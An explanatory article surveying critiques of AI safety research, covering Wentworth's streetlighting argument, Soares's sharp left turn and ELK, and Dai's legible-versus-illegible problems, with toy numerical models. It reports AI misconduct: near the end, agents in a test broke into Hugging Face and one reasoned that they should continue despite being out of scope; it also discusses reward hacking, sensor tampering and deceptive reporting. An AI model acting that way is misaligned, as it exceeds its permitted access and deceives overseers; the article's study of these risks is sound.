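# Critiques of AI Safety Research: Easy Problems, Low Output and Little Attention

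## What the complaints are and what would count as evidence

AI safety researchers try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. They test what new systems can do, train them to behave as their makers intend, build tools to monitor and stop them, and look for theoretical ways to keep a system safe when it is much more capable than its designers. Critics make three complaints: that researchers choose problems because they are easy, that the results are worth little compared with the danger that justifies the work, and that most AI researchers and most of the public focus on other things. Many of the critics are safety researchers themselves.

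### What safety researchers do

AI safety research has no agreed definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) covers only technical work on general-purpose systems such as chatbots. It divides this work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in operation, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also includes organisational processes and governance standards. Under either definition, safety research has a different aim from capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, although one piece of work can serve both aims.

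Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. A typical question is how to train a chatbot to correct users' mistakes when users prefer agreement. As Casper and Mindermann point out, scientists still largely do not know what goals, if any, current systems have, so alignment researchers work on behaviour rather than goals. A system could pass every test of behaviour and still have goals that nobody intended. Much of the disagreement over the field's value depends on how seriously people take that possibility.

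Researchers take two quite different approaches to alignment. Prosaic alignment assumes that developers will build advanced AI with methods much like today's machine learning, so researchers can learn about dangerous future systems by studying current models. A researcher taking this approach might ask whether a training method that stops a small model from cheating on its tasks still works on a model a hundred times larger. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, beliefs and agency are. A researcher in this area might ask under what conditions an agent would let a person switch it off, given that it cannot reach its goal once it is off.

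Three more terms refer to particular techniques, most of them prosaic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce outputs that people rate more highly. Researchers ask, for instance, how much this teaches a model to flatter its raters. Scalable oversight covers methods that could let people judge AI work that is too hard for them to check directly. One question is whether a judge who cannot follow a long proof could still spot the error in it by listening to two AI systems argue about it. Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers in this area ask, for example, whether a model that states a falsehood still represents the correct answer internally.

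### From a few theorists to government institutes

In the 2000s the field was a handful of theorists. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could turn out so well or so badly that alignment research has to come first. Yudkowsky argues that any such machine built with current methods will escape control and cause human extinction. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the agent foundations programme. The style changed with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written mostly by people at Google Brain and OpenAI. It describes five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is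 quicker (side effects), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It might throw out somebody's phone because it cannot keep asking whose things are whose (scalable oversight), try a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), or carry its office habits on to a factory floor (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues said they wanted problems "ready for experimentation today", and they thought that discussing superintelligent agents could lead to imprecise speculation. They also expected the same basic difficulties to matter more as systems improved, so they saw the convenient problems as early forms of the serious ones. Critics have disputed this view ever since. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) applied three of the definitions to real cases and looked for what the framework did not adequately address in each. Meanwhile, the field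 had grown too large for any single agenda to cover. Contributors to the Singapore document include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, and of state safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea.

### Three claims that come apart

The complaint about problem choice concerns what researchers work on and why. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, puts it most bluntly in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which holds that most of the field works on what is easy and neglects the plausible bottlenecks to human survival, a habit he calls streetlighting. The complaint about value is that, whatever researchers' reasons for picking a problem, their answers have done little to reduce the danger. The complaint about attention is mostly about people outside safety research, namely the AI researchers, politicians and citizens who give the danger little of their time.

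Some of these complaints can be true of a field while others are false, though people often treat them as one. Suppose ten thousand well-paid researchers spend a decade making chatbots more polite, and newspapers follow every result. That field gets plenty of attention but works on the wrong problem. Suppose instead that a dozen unknown researchers choose the hardest problem there is and solve half of it. Only the complaint about attention is true of them. If they had got nowhere, their choice would still have been sound, but their output would be worth little. Something like this may have happened to agent foundations. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, who considers the programme's broad goals essential to any serious approach, writes that MIRI "essentially declared defeat".

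Researchers might also choose a problem because it is easy and still find the answer everyone needed. Wentworth grants that his account of why easy work spreads through the field is compatible with the easy things being the right things. So even good evidence that researchers prefer easy problems does not show that their results are worthless. A correct solution can also do harm. Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* that solving the problems company leaders already understand may only lead them to release a dangerous system sooner.

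### Why the value of the work is hard to measure

Safety researchers cannot count cases of the outcome most of them care about, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping human control. A medical researcher, by contrast, can compare deaths among patients who took a drug and patients who did not. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* contrasts safety research with mainstream AI research, in which researchers try to create a capability and can see whether the system performs the task. Safety researchers try to ensure that something never happens. If it never does, their work may have prevented it, or the danger may always have been small.

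Researchers also can't run the decisive experiment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), explains that testing directly whether a very capable system is aligned would mean placing it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Since that is out of the question, researchers measure proxies: how honest a model is in tests, what probes of its internal activity detect, and how a weaker model behaves after someone has deliberately trained a flaw into it. Someone then has to judge what these proxies imply about whether the very capable system is aligned, and reasonable experts can disagree about that.

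Other sciences recover from bad judgement because later results expose it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Experiments and a better theory eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. In alignment, the result that exposes a mistake could be the disaster the research was meant to prevent. They conclude that at any given moment most alignment research could be right or wrong, and that people in the field might not be able to tell which. Doing more studies helps less than one might hope, because studies that share assumptions and methods can all be wrong together.

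This argument is strongest for systems that do not exist yet, and it should not be applied to the whole field. Some harms are happening now, and researchers can track them. Casper and Mindermann report that frontier models hallucinate less than they did. They also cite a 2025 study in which members of the public found over 60,000 ways to make 19 commercial models misbehave, and they judge that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods. Researchers working on misuse and reliability therefore get ordinary feedback on their work. How much can be inferred about loss of control from success in these areas is still disputed.

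When something can't be measured directly, people use proxies. The usual ones in any science are papers and citations, which show what other researchers read and build on. Benchmarks, which are standard tests that yield a score, seem to measure safety more directly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only for risks that their designers had defined in advance. Two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. In 79%, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, which doesn't measure how bad a failure would be or how often the situation arises.

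They suggest a correction for the second omission, which multiplies the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

In tests, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hateful or toxic content. These rates are similar, but hateful requests were nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in a large collection of real conversations. The formula therefore gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request in 100,000 queries and about 7 unrefused hateful ones. Even these corrected figures count answers and don't measure how much harm follows from them. As Yu and colleagues remark, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

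Measuring progress on alignment itself faces a deeper obstacle. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that scoring how well a system's objective matches the intended one requires a formal statement of the intended objective. Anyone who had that statement could use it to build a better objective, so for complex goals the benchmark requires much of the solution in advance. The shortage of good measures probably also contributes to the complaint about problem choice. In Wentworth's account, funders can see that a researcher is making progress on something but can hardly tell whether it bears on survival, so they reward the progress.

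### Who complains, and from which direction

Wentworth speaks for theorists who think the field's usual work is too easy, while other critics think the field is too theoretical. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) is as gloomy as Wentworth about the state of alignment, but doubts that mathematical proofs will help, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment and rough intuition. Both camps think researchers are neglecting the core problem, but they disagree about whether solving it requires more theory or more experiments.

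Scholars of AI ethics, who study present harms such as discrimination by automated systems, more often find safety research too narrow. Roytburg and Miller call their main charge the Distraction Argument: talent, money and public concern go to improbable catastrophes while AI already harms people, especially marginalised groups. This is the opposite of the complaint that safety research gets too little attention, since it implies that the danger safety researchers worry about already gets too much. Open attacks are rare in the research literature. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to rate how 3,536 ethics and safety papers treat the other field, and it rated only 32 as confrontational. In about 95% of the papers, the writers did not engage with the other field at all. A related worry, raised in a Reboot essay, is that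 alignment methods companies develop while building products may not suit the task of averting catastrophe.

Some AI researchers doubt the danger. If they are right, even brilliant safety research prevents little harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records disagreement among its own experts about how severe the risks may become. Some safety researchers accept the danger but think alignment is nearly solved, which would make much further work on it redundant. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds little scientific consensus on how hard alignment is, and quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty could lie anywhere "from very easy to impossible".

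These critics will interpret the same result differently. Suppose a new training method halves the rate at which a model gives dangerous advice. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved will see this as further progress. A theorist like Wentworth may accept every number in the paper but reply that the method will fail on systems that can deceive their testers.

### What each kind of evidence can bear on

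We can use arguments to judge which problems researchers should work on and whether solving them would help. An argument can show that a research programme would fail to prevent catastrophe even if every experiment in it succeeded, which the experiments cannot show. Its weak point is usually a premise about future systems that the other side does not accept. Arguments also cannot establish how many researchers make a given mistake.

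Case histories compare what a research programme promised with what it delivered, so they provide evidence about the programme's value. They can also record why researchers took up a problem and why they dropped it. But whoever selects the cases can favour failures or successes.

The strongest evidence that a method does what its inventors claim comes from controlled tests, in which researchers compare models with and without it. This evidence is only about the models tested, and applying it to much more capable systems takes the same contestable judgement that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

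Counts of papers, people and money are evidence of how much attention safety research gets and how researchers divide their work among problems, but not of their motives or the value of their findings. The counts also depend on which sources are searched. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add preprints from laboratory websites to their collection because much new safety work appears as preprints and blog posts, which a search of conference proceedings would miss.

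Surveys record what people believe, so answers from other AI researchers and the public bear directly on the complaint that safety research gets little attention. Answers from safety researchers can show how many of them agree with a critic like Wentworth, but they can't settle whether the field works on the wrong problems, because the majority could be mistaken either way.

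## The argument that the field selects for easy problems

John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears. He takes it as given that most alignment researchers work on the wrong problems. He remarks that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would fill hundreds of pages, and refers doubters to other essays, including one by Nate Soares of MIRI. He tries to explain how a field of people who want to prevent a catastrophe could spend most of its time on problems that won't decide whether it happens.

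### How easy problems could take over

Wentworth's main explanation has three premises. Easy problems give visible results sooner than hard ones. Researchers carry on, and funders keep paying them, when there are visible results. The visibility of a result is a poor guide to its worth. If all three are true, easy problems will come to dominate the field whether or not they matter.

Wentworth illustrates the argument with two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter the field through a training programme or a short grant. Alice picks eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the report. Bob picks debate, a scalable oversight method in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. After a few months Alice understands why ELK is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical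 governance. Bob has some small but tangible outputs, so he keeps going and his funders keep funding him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to be a bottleneck. The field has lost Alice, who learned more about the harder problem, even though nobody was foolish or dishonest.

The story depends on Wentworth's judgement of the two problems. One commenter called it massively overconfident about both, because theorists have found worst cases in which ELK and debate methods fail but have not shown that a combination of partial methods would fail too. If debate turned out to be a large part of the answer, Bob would have been right to work on it.

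Some invented numbers make the mechanism easier to inspect. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems, where each has a 5% chance per year of a visible result, and 50 start on easy problems, where the chance is 60%. Funders renew only those who have a result to show. After *t* years the expected numbers are

hard: 50 × 0.05ᵗ  easy: 50 × 0.6ᵗ

which gives the following field (the fractions of a person are averages).

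| | On hard problems | On easy problems | Share on easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one year | 2.5 | 30 | 92% |
| After two years | 0.125 | 18 | 99% |

In the model, two years are enough to nearly eliminate work on hard problems. But the calculation doesn't include the value of the work. The table would be the same if results on hard problems would save humanity and results on easy ones were useless, or if the reverse were true. So the model can explain why a field concentrates on easy problems but, as Wentworth grants, can't show that the concentration is a mistake.

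The table also leaves out newcomers, who make a large difference. If 50 new people start on each kind of problem every year under the same rule, the field settles at 50 / (1 − 0.05), or about 53 people, on hard problems and 50 / (1 − 0.6), or 125, on easy ones. About 70% of the field then works on easy problems, far less than 99%. Making the hard problems harder barely changes this, because the newcomers alone keep 50 people on them. Easy problems would dominate almost totally, as Wentworth describes, only if funders renewed easy work much more than 60% of the time or newcomers already preferred easy problems when they arrived.

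### Flinching, and the thinkers that companies adopt

Wentworth thinks newcomers do prefer easy problems. His example is Carol, who is interested in ELK and notices that the sensors used to monitor a system might be tampered with, perhaps undetectably. Developers normally find a fault, fix it and try again, but they can't fix a fault they never see. Carol briefly wonders whether one could manage without accurate feedback from the sensors. According to *The Field of AI Alignment*, this is the first time she has thought about the core of ELK. She can't see where to begin, and within seconds she goes back to something easier.

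In Wentworth's account, Carol flinches away from the hard problem before she has a reason to avoid it. She may then introduce an assumption that removes the difficulty and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that solving an easier version is useful marginal progress, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks she usually doesn't consider the matter, because the people around her act as if her work is useful.

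His evidence is thin. He mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. He reports that they very reliably added simplifying assumptions, then declared the puzzle impossible without them. This account is second-hand, and the levels of a commercial game have solutions, while a research problem may not. One commenter doubted that alignment researchers flinch in this way, since their community rewards people for pointing out new difficulties.

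The claim is also very hard to test. Wentworth writes that someone who is flinching can always find another rationalisation, so he can learn nothing from a researcher's stated reasons. But researchers with good reasons for simplifying a problem would say the same things as Carol. Mathematicians routinely solve a simpler version first, and engineers have built complicated machines that way. Researchers also have ordinary reasons to study near-term systems: the systems may be dangerous themselves, their failures provide feedback, and developers may use them to supervise later systems. Carol would differ from a sensible engineer if she never went back to the hard version, but Wentworth gives no evidence about how often researchers go back.

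Wentworth makes a separate claim about companies, again with invented characters. Sam runs an AI company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He needs a safety strategy, perhaps for political cover, or perhaps because he is sincerely worried and good at deceiving himself. He consults two safety thinkers. Eliezer believes that alignment is very difficult and that racing is incompatible with it. Paul's views could be read generously as implying that racing is sometimes good. Sam adopts Paul's views, and the version that spreads through his company is more favorable to racing than anything Paul believes. The characters share first names with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Yudkowsky, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, although Wentworth says he chose the names for no particular reason.

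Sam can select among ideas in this way even if no researcher prefers easy work. Wentworth's opponents dispute this claim least. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment*, who gave the post a negative score, wrote that companies certainly have incentives to think alignment is easy. A commenter elsewhere estimated that more than half of the field's talent works at the leading companies. This was an impression, not a count, but if it is roughly right, these incentives reach a large part of the field. Another commenter suggested a more mundane mechanism. Companies need engineering-heavy work, so they hire excellent engineers, who make quick progress on well-specified problems and spend little time asking which problems to specify.

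### Why the easy problems might be the wrong ones

Selection, flinching and company incentives could all exist in a field that was working on the right problems, so Wentworth needs a separate argument that AI safety isn't. He borrows much of it from Soares, who made it in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem* and then in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*.

Soares thinks the hardest parts of alignment are technical rather than moral. He thinks it is harder to work out how to aim a very capable system at anything in particular than to decide where to aim it. He gives the example of building a system that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a simple concept, and defining it doesn't require settling any question about human values. Even so, he thinks researchers have basically no idea how to build such a system. They could train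 one to make diamond-like things in many test environments, but he expects it would do something else once it became capable enough.

He expects this because capabilities may generalise further than alignment does. A capability generalises when it keeps working in situations unlike those in training. General skills, such as planning or working out how things function, are useful almost everywhere, and failures tend to correct them. For example, a builder with wrong beliefs about steel finds out when the bridge collapses. Nothing corrects a goal in the same way, because a system can fully achieve a goal that is slightly wrong. So in unfamiliar situations, a system might keep its skills but stop behaving well. Soares calls this the sharp left turn, and thinks it would probably break many of the safety properties the system had before.

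The usual analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, and humans evolved a sex drive, which served that end well for a very long time. Then human abilities grew far beyond the environment that had shaped them. People invented contraception, and their desires no longer produced the result that selection had favoured.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says that a big part of his pessimism is that almost nobody seems to be working on the challenges he considers central. People often suppose he is pessimistic because he thinks alignment is extraordinarily difficult technically, which he calls flatly false.

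### Soares's argument applied to ELK

ELK is a good test because Soares discusses it and Wentworth uses it too. Suppose an AI system guards a jewel that people can see only through a camera. A thief could put a photograph of the jewel in front of the lens. The system might know about the photograph, so its designers train an extra component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "is the jewel still there?" from the system's internal activity. But the people who grade the reporter's answers during training also see only the camera image. A reporter that answers with what a person watching the camera would believe therefore gets the same grades as one that answers with what the system knows.

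Soares objects that even if researchers overcome this and the reporter is honest throughout training, its abilities are liable to drop sharply when people need them most, just as the system's own capabilities start to grow rapidly. The system would start to think in ways that it never used in training, and a reporter trained on the old ways of thinking would have no basis for interpreting the new ones.

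A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the group that developed ELK, found this too vague to help. In the researcher's view, it meant either only that ELK might be unsolvable, or that the system would learn things by some route other than training, in which case the reporter would have to follow that route too. ARC works by writing down a specific algorithm, looking for a specific case in which it does the wrong thing, and revising it. The researcher did not yet see the sharp left turn as a common cause of the failures found this way. Another defender of ELK replied that it was never meant to deal with the sharp left turn. The defender saw it as part of a solution to a different problem, that of giving a system the right training signal in the first place.

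A limited form of Soares's point still holds after these replies. If the sharp left turn happens as he describes, an honest reporter built before it would give little assurance afterwards, and a plan that relied on ELK alone would fail. But that doesn't make ELK easy or useless, and it may be one of several things a complete plan needs.

Whether the sharp left turn will happen depends on where a system's abilities come from. If they come mostly from training, developers give feedback as the system improves and have many chances to correct it. Soares expects large gains to come from elsewhere, much as people owe many of their modern abilities to culture and textbooks rather than to their genes. A system that taught itself while running could change a great deal between corrections. Critics also dispute the analogy with evolution, which never acted on anyone's goals directly. It shaped the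 brain's learning and reward systems, and each person's goals then developed through experience. On this view, predictions about what a trained system will value should be based on how people develop values during their lifetimes. One researcher whose views Soares had criticised gave Soares's picture a probability of perhaps 20%. Another thought the sharp left turn unlikely and said he had found it hard to understand why Soares was so confident.

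Wentworth and Soares classify ELK differently, which is awkward for Wentworth. In his story, ELK is the hard problem that Alice gives up and Carol flinches from, while Soares counts it among the plans that miss the hard bits. Soares also criticised the plans by inventing dialogue for the people behind them, and one reader objected that he should have quoted what they had published. In the dialogue, Wentworth admits that he works only occasionally on the part of his research that Soares thinks addresses the real problem, but the real Wentworth replied that this was not how he spent his time.

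### The defence from tractability

The most detailed reply to Wentworth came from a commenter who accepted that streetlighting exists but thought much of what Wentworth describes is a sensible way to choose problems. The commenter argued that researchers should consider tractability, the progress they can expect from an extra unit of effort, and that doing so becomes a problem only when they can't also consider relevance.

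The invented field above shows what is at stake. A year of work on a hard problem has a 5% chance of a result and a year on an easy problem has a 60% chance. If results are all that matters, the hard problem is the better choice only when

0.05 × (value of a hard result) > 0.6 × (value of an easy result)

that is, when a hard result is worth more than 12 times as much as an easy one. Someone who thinks easy results are worth nothing will choose the hard problem at any odds. Someone who thinks they are worth a fifth as much will choose the easy one. A real research manager would also count what people learn from failure, and would expect the tenth person on a problem to add less than the first. Nobody in this dispute has offered an estimate of the ratio for any real pair of problems.

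Relevance is hard to judge because theorists disagree about which problems are the core ones. The commenter noted that the lists of hard problems Wentworth relies on all differ, and that Christiano once wrote out 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list, so most of these people must be wrong about something important. A researcher who picks a core problem from a mistaken list and refuses to drop it can waste a career. The commenter guessed that such stubbornness has damaged alignment as much as streetlighting has, and gave the example of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He estimated, though he was unsure, that it once took up about 30% of researchers' time. He also thought it was popular partly because of streetlighting, since MIRI's leaders thought several problems were essential and decision theory was the one they could best hire for. If he is right, theorists can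 drift towards convenient problems as easily as experimenters can.

He also argued that nobody can work on a core problem as theorists usually state it. "We don't know what is going on inside these systems" is an observation that gives researchers no specific task. They can work on a problem like "Edit a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data", because they can try a method and find out whether it worked. In his view, the field advances by finding methods that solve well-defined problems like this and will also be useful in a plan for much more capable systems, and researchers should change direction as they learn. For example, he approved when Redwood Research, a safety organisation, gave up interpretability. Explaining enough of a model's thinking to solve alignment looked too hard, and other plans looked viable.

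Wentworth had raised an objection to this approach two years earlier, in the discussion under Soares's essay. If turning a vague worry into a precise problem is the hard part, people who always begin with precise problems will never do it. ARC's researcher replied that a problem can be concrete without being formal, and that it is enough to have specific examples of the difficulty and be ready to change one's mind if they turn out wrong. Another participant warned that someone following Wentworth's advice could search forever for the exact statement of a difficulty that doesn't exist.

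### Is alignment worse than other fields?

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, replied instead that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. In his view, condemning alignment research because most of it is poor holds it to a standard that hardly any field meets.

Wentworth agreed about the proportion, but complained that in alignment the poor work also attracts the most imitators and attention. Gao thought the same had been true of capabilities research, which succeeded anyway. For a long time researchers looked down on making models larger because it wasn't novel. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper that showed how predictably models improve with size. Older language researchers insisted that neural networks were learning surface patterns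 and making no progress on real understanding. They had a theory of what the true problem was and dismissed whatever didn't address it, and Gao thinks Wentworth may be making the same mistake. The comparison is limited, because capabilities researchers could find out they were wrong by building a larger model and trying it, but alignment researchers lack that kind of test for systems that could do serious harm.

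Under this questioning Wentworth made a large exception. He said that he doesn't usually count interpretability as prosaic alignment, that the pressures in it don't seem too bad although 90% of the work is poor, and that with ten times as long as the world seems to have it might plausibly handle the core problems. Gao then offered him four more areas:

- building small models that show a suspected failure, such as deception, to see what produces it
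- studying why neural networks sometimes generalise and sometimes don't
- designing reward models, which score a system's outputs in training, that stay accurate when the system tries hard to exploit them
- scalable oversight

Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning systems significantly smarter than people, though he later made an exception for one mathematical strand of the work on generalisation. He thought many of them might be useful as propaganda, because their demonstrations could frighten people. A reader wondered how scalable oversight could be useless if developers intend to hand alignment research over to AI systems, since somebody will have to check their work.

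Wentworth's test in this exchange was whether a piece of work would still be relevant after researchers had solved the rest of the problem and several things had changed in ways nobody can yet predict. The test doesn't depend on how easy the work is. Researchers who applied it would still disagree about the answers, because these depend on what future systems will be like.

None of these critics denies that easy problems give visible results sooner, or that researchers and funders respond to visible results. The defender of tractability even gave the example that alignment papers often exaggerate how realistic their assumptions are because this helps them get published. The dispute is over whether visibility is a poor guide to worth. Nearly everyone accepts that a visible result may be worth little, but Wentworth's verdict on the field depends on the much stronger claim that most of the visible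 work of recent years bears on no plausible bottleneck. That claim depends on forecasts like Soares's, which several of the people best placed to assess them reject or treat as one possibility among others. The selection model therefore gives funders good reason to look hard at what they reward, but little reason to think that any particular line of research is useless.

### The dispute over who enters the field

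Wentworth blames recruitment for much of the trouble. As he understands it, most newcomers of the past few years first encountered alignment in university clubs connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He describes the members as fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates from fairly typical universities, and says they lack the skill to see any way into the core problems. He puts the required level at roughly that of a postdoctoral physicist, although he has only an undergraduate degree and says that credentials don't matter if someone has the skill. He would recruit people at that level into a community mostly separate from the existing field. His model for this is ILIAD, a theory conference where, he says, most participants saw routes into the hard problems and so had no reason to avoid them.

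The later reviewer who scored the post negatively says Wentworth is wrong on easily checked facts, including the technical background of people at MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. According to Ryan Kidd of MATS, the stereotypical participant is now a physics PhD or an established technical professional. Wentworth's and Kidd's descriptions could both be partly true, because a student who joins a club at nineteen may reach MATS with a doctorate at twenty-eight. But Kidd's account is a problem for Wentworth's remedy. If dozens of people with doctorates in physics and machine learning already work on alignment, and most of the field is still streetlighting, a lack of technical skill can't be the main cause of the streetlighting.

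Other readers doubted that physicists have the right skills. One argued that the hard parts need people who can stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade between his first inkling of relativity and the finished theory. Wentworth answered that he values physicists more for how much applied mathematics they know than for their raw intelligence, because people usually get started on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they have seen before. He thinks self-study could in principle supply most of this knowledge, and that the main obstacle is staying motivated.

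Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise ILIAD, Wentworth's favourite example, shares some of Wentworth's concerns but was uneasy to see the conference used in what he called a culture war. He finds blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly. He considers research on debate vitally important and is excited by sparse autoencoders, interpretability tools that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, many of which people can name. Two people who reviewed *The Field of AI Alignment* a year later scored it −4 and +4. The favourable reviewer found the points about recruitment and flinching insightful, but thought people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the problem.

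The defender of tractability would change the incentives and leave recruitment alone. He suggested that funders reward plans that at least try to work for systems much more capable than people, support workshops where researchers can present progress that a conference would not recognise, and pay more to researchers whose results are hard for outsiders to see. The last proposal faces the difficulty described in Wentworth's model. If good work on a hard problem produces no visible results for years, a funder can't use results to tell a researcher who is making slow progress from one who is stuck.

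## The argument that solving easy problems may not help

Wentworth thinks that easy problems crowd out the ones that matter. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) that researchers can even put the world in more danger by correctly solving a real safety problem.

Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it, so that they probably won't release a system, or allow its release, while the problem looks unsolved. One of his examples is a chatbot that helps terrorists build biological weapons. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot, so that leaders may well go ahead with a release before it is solved. If leaders wait only for the legible problems to be solved, solving those brings the release forward and leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible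 ones.

### A worked timeline

Suppose researchers need 3 years to solve the legible problems and 5 to solve the illegible ones, and companies wait only for the legible ones. The companies then release the system after 3 years and run it unsafely for 2. If extra staff help solve the legible problems in 2 years instead, the companies release the system a year earlier and run it unsafely for 3.

unsafe period = time to solve the illegible problems − time to release

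The extra staff could also do something else, and the result depends heavily on what they do.

| What the extra staff do | Release | Illegible problems solved | Unsafe period |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no extra staff | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| Solve legible problems | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 years |
| Solve illegible problems | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 year |
| Explain the illegible problems to leaders | Year 5 | Year 5 | None |

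The last row shows why Dai thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He also accepts an odd consequence, that once leaders understand a problem, further work on it can turn from helpful to harmful if other problems remain illegible. He concludes that researchers should be ready to move on. He criticises MIRI on these grounds because it warns the public mainly about misaligned AI taking over. If somebody found a convincing solution to that, the public would see no reason left to hold back on AI.

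One commenter distrusted any argument that people shouldn't improve something because others will respond badly to the improvement. Dai answered that the usual argument against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it before it is safe or fails to secure it. Anyone who accepts only one of these arguments needs a reason for treating them differently, and the commenter's reason was that capabilities researchers build the dangerous thing directly.

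This conclusion depends on the assumption that companies wait for the legible problems to be solved before releasing the system. If they release it after 2 years regardless, it runs for 3 years with the illegible problems unsolved, with or without the extra staff. Without the extra staff, the legible problems also remain unsolved for the first of those years, so in this case adding staff helps and has no downside.

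Solving the legible problems might also speed up work on the illegible ones. The extra staff take a year off the legible problems, so they must take more than a year off the illegible ones to shorten the unsafe period. If the 5 years fall to 4.5, the unsafe period is 2.5 years, which is still worse than 2. If they fall to 3.5, it is 1.5 years. Dai attributes a similar defence to Paul Christiano, who saw RLHF as a way to build the knowledge that researchers would need to align much more capable systems. The commenter who distrusted the shape of Dai's argument worried instead that RLHF had made the illegible problems worse. If it lengthened the 5 years to 6, the unsafe period would be 4 years, but nobody has measured the effect in either direction.

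Legible failures can also do serious harm themselves. Let L be the yearly harm from legible failures until researchers fix them, and let I be the yearly harm from running a system with illegible problems. The totals are

without extra staff: 3L + 2I  with extra staff: 2L + 3I

so the extra staff reduce the total harm exactly when L is greater than I. For Dai, I includes a chance of human extinction and is therefore very large. But L is not zero, even for systems that no company has released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. As Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, relates, an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called this a misalignment incident. One agent wrote that the break-in was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible, its peers were doing it, and they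 should continue.

### Do companies wait?

A commenter on Dai's post called its premise the "halt assumption" and doubted it, writing that alignment problems plainly remain unsolved and nobody important is halting anything. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". In reply to a similar objection, Dai said that people could replace "legible" in his argument with "actually likely to gate deployment". With that change the logic holds, but somebody has to find out which problems are likely to gate deployment.

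OpenAI's decisions in the late summer of 2026 are the best evidence so far. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its next model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it said it would release the model soon and limit the strongest hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra broadly. OpenAI's leaders recognised a danger, added safeguards and went ahead, which fits Dai's description well.

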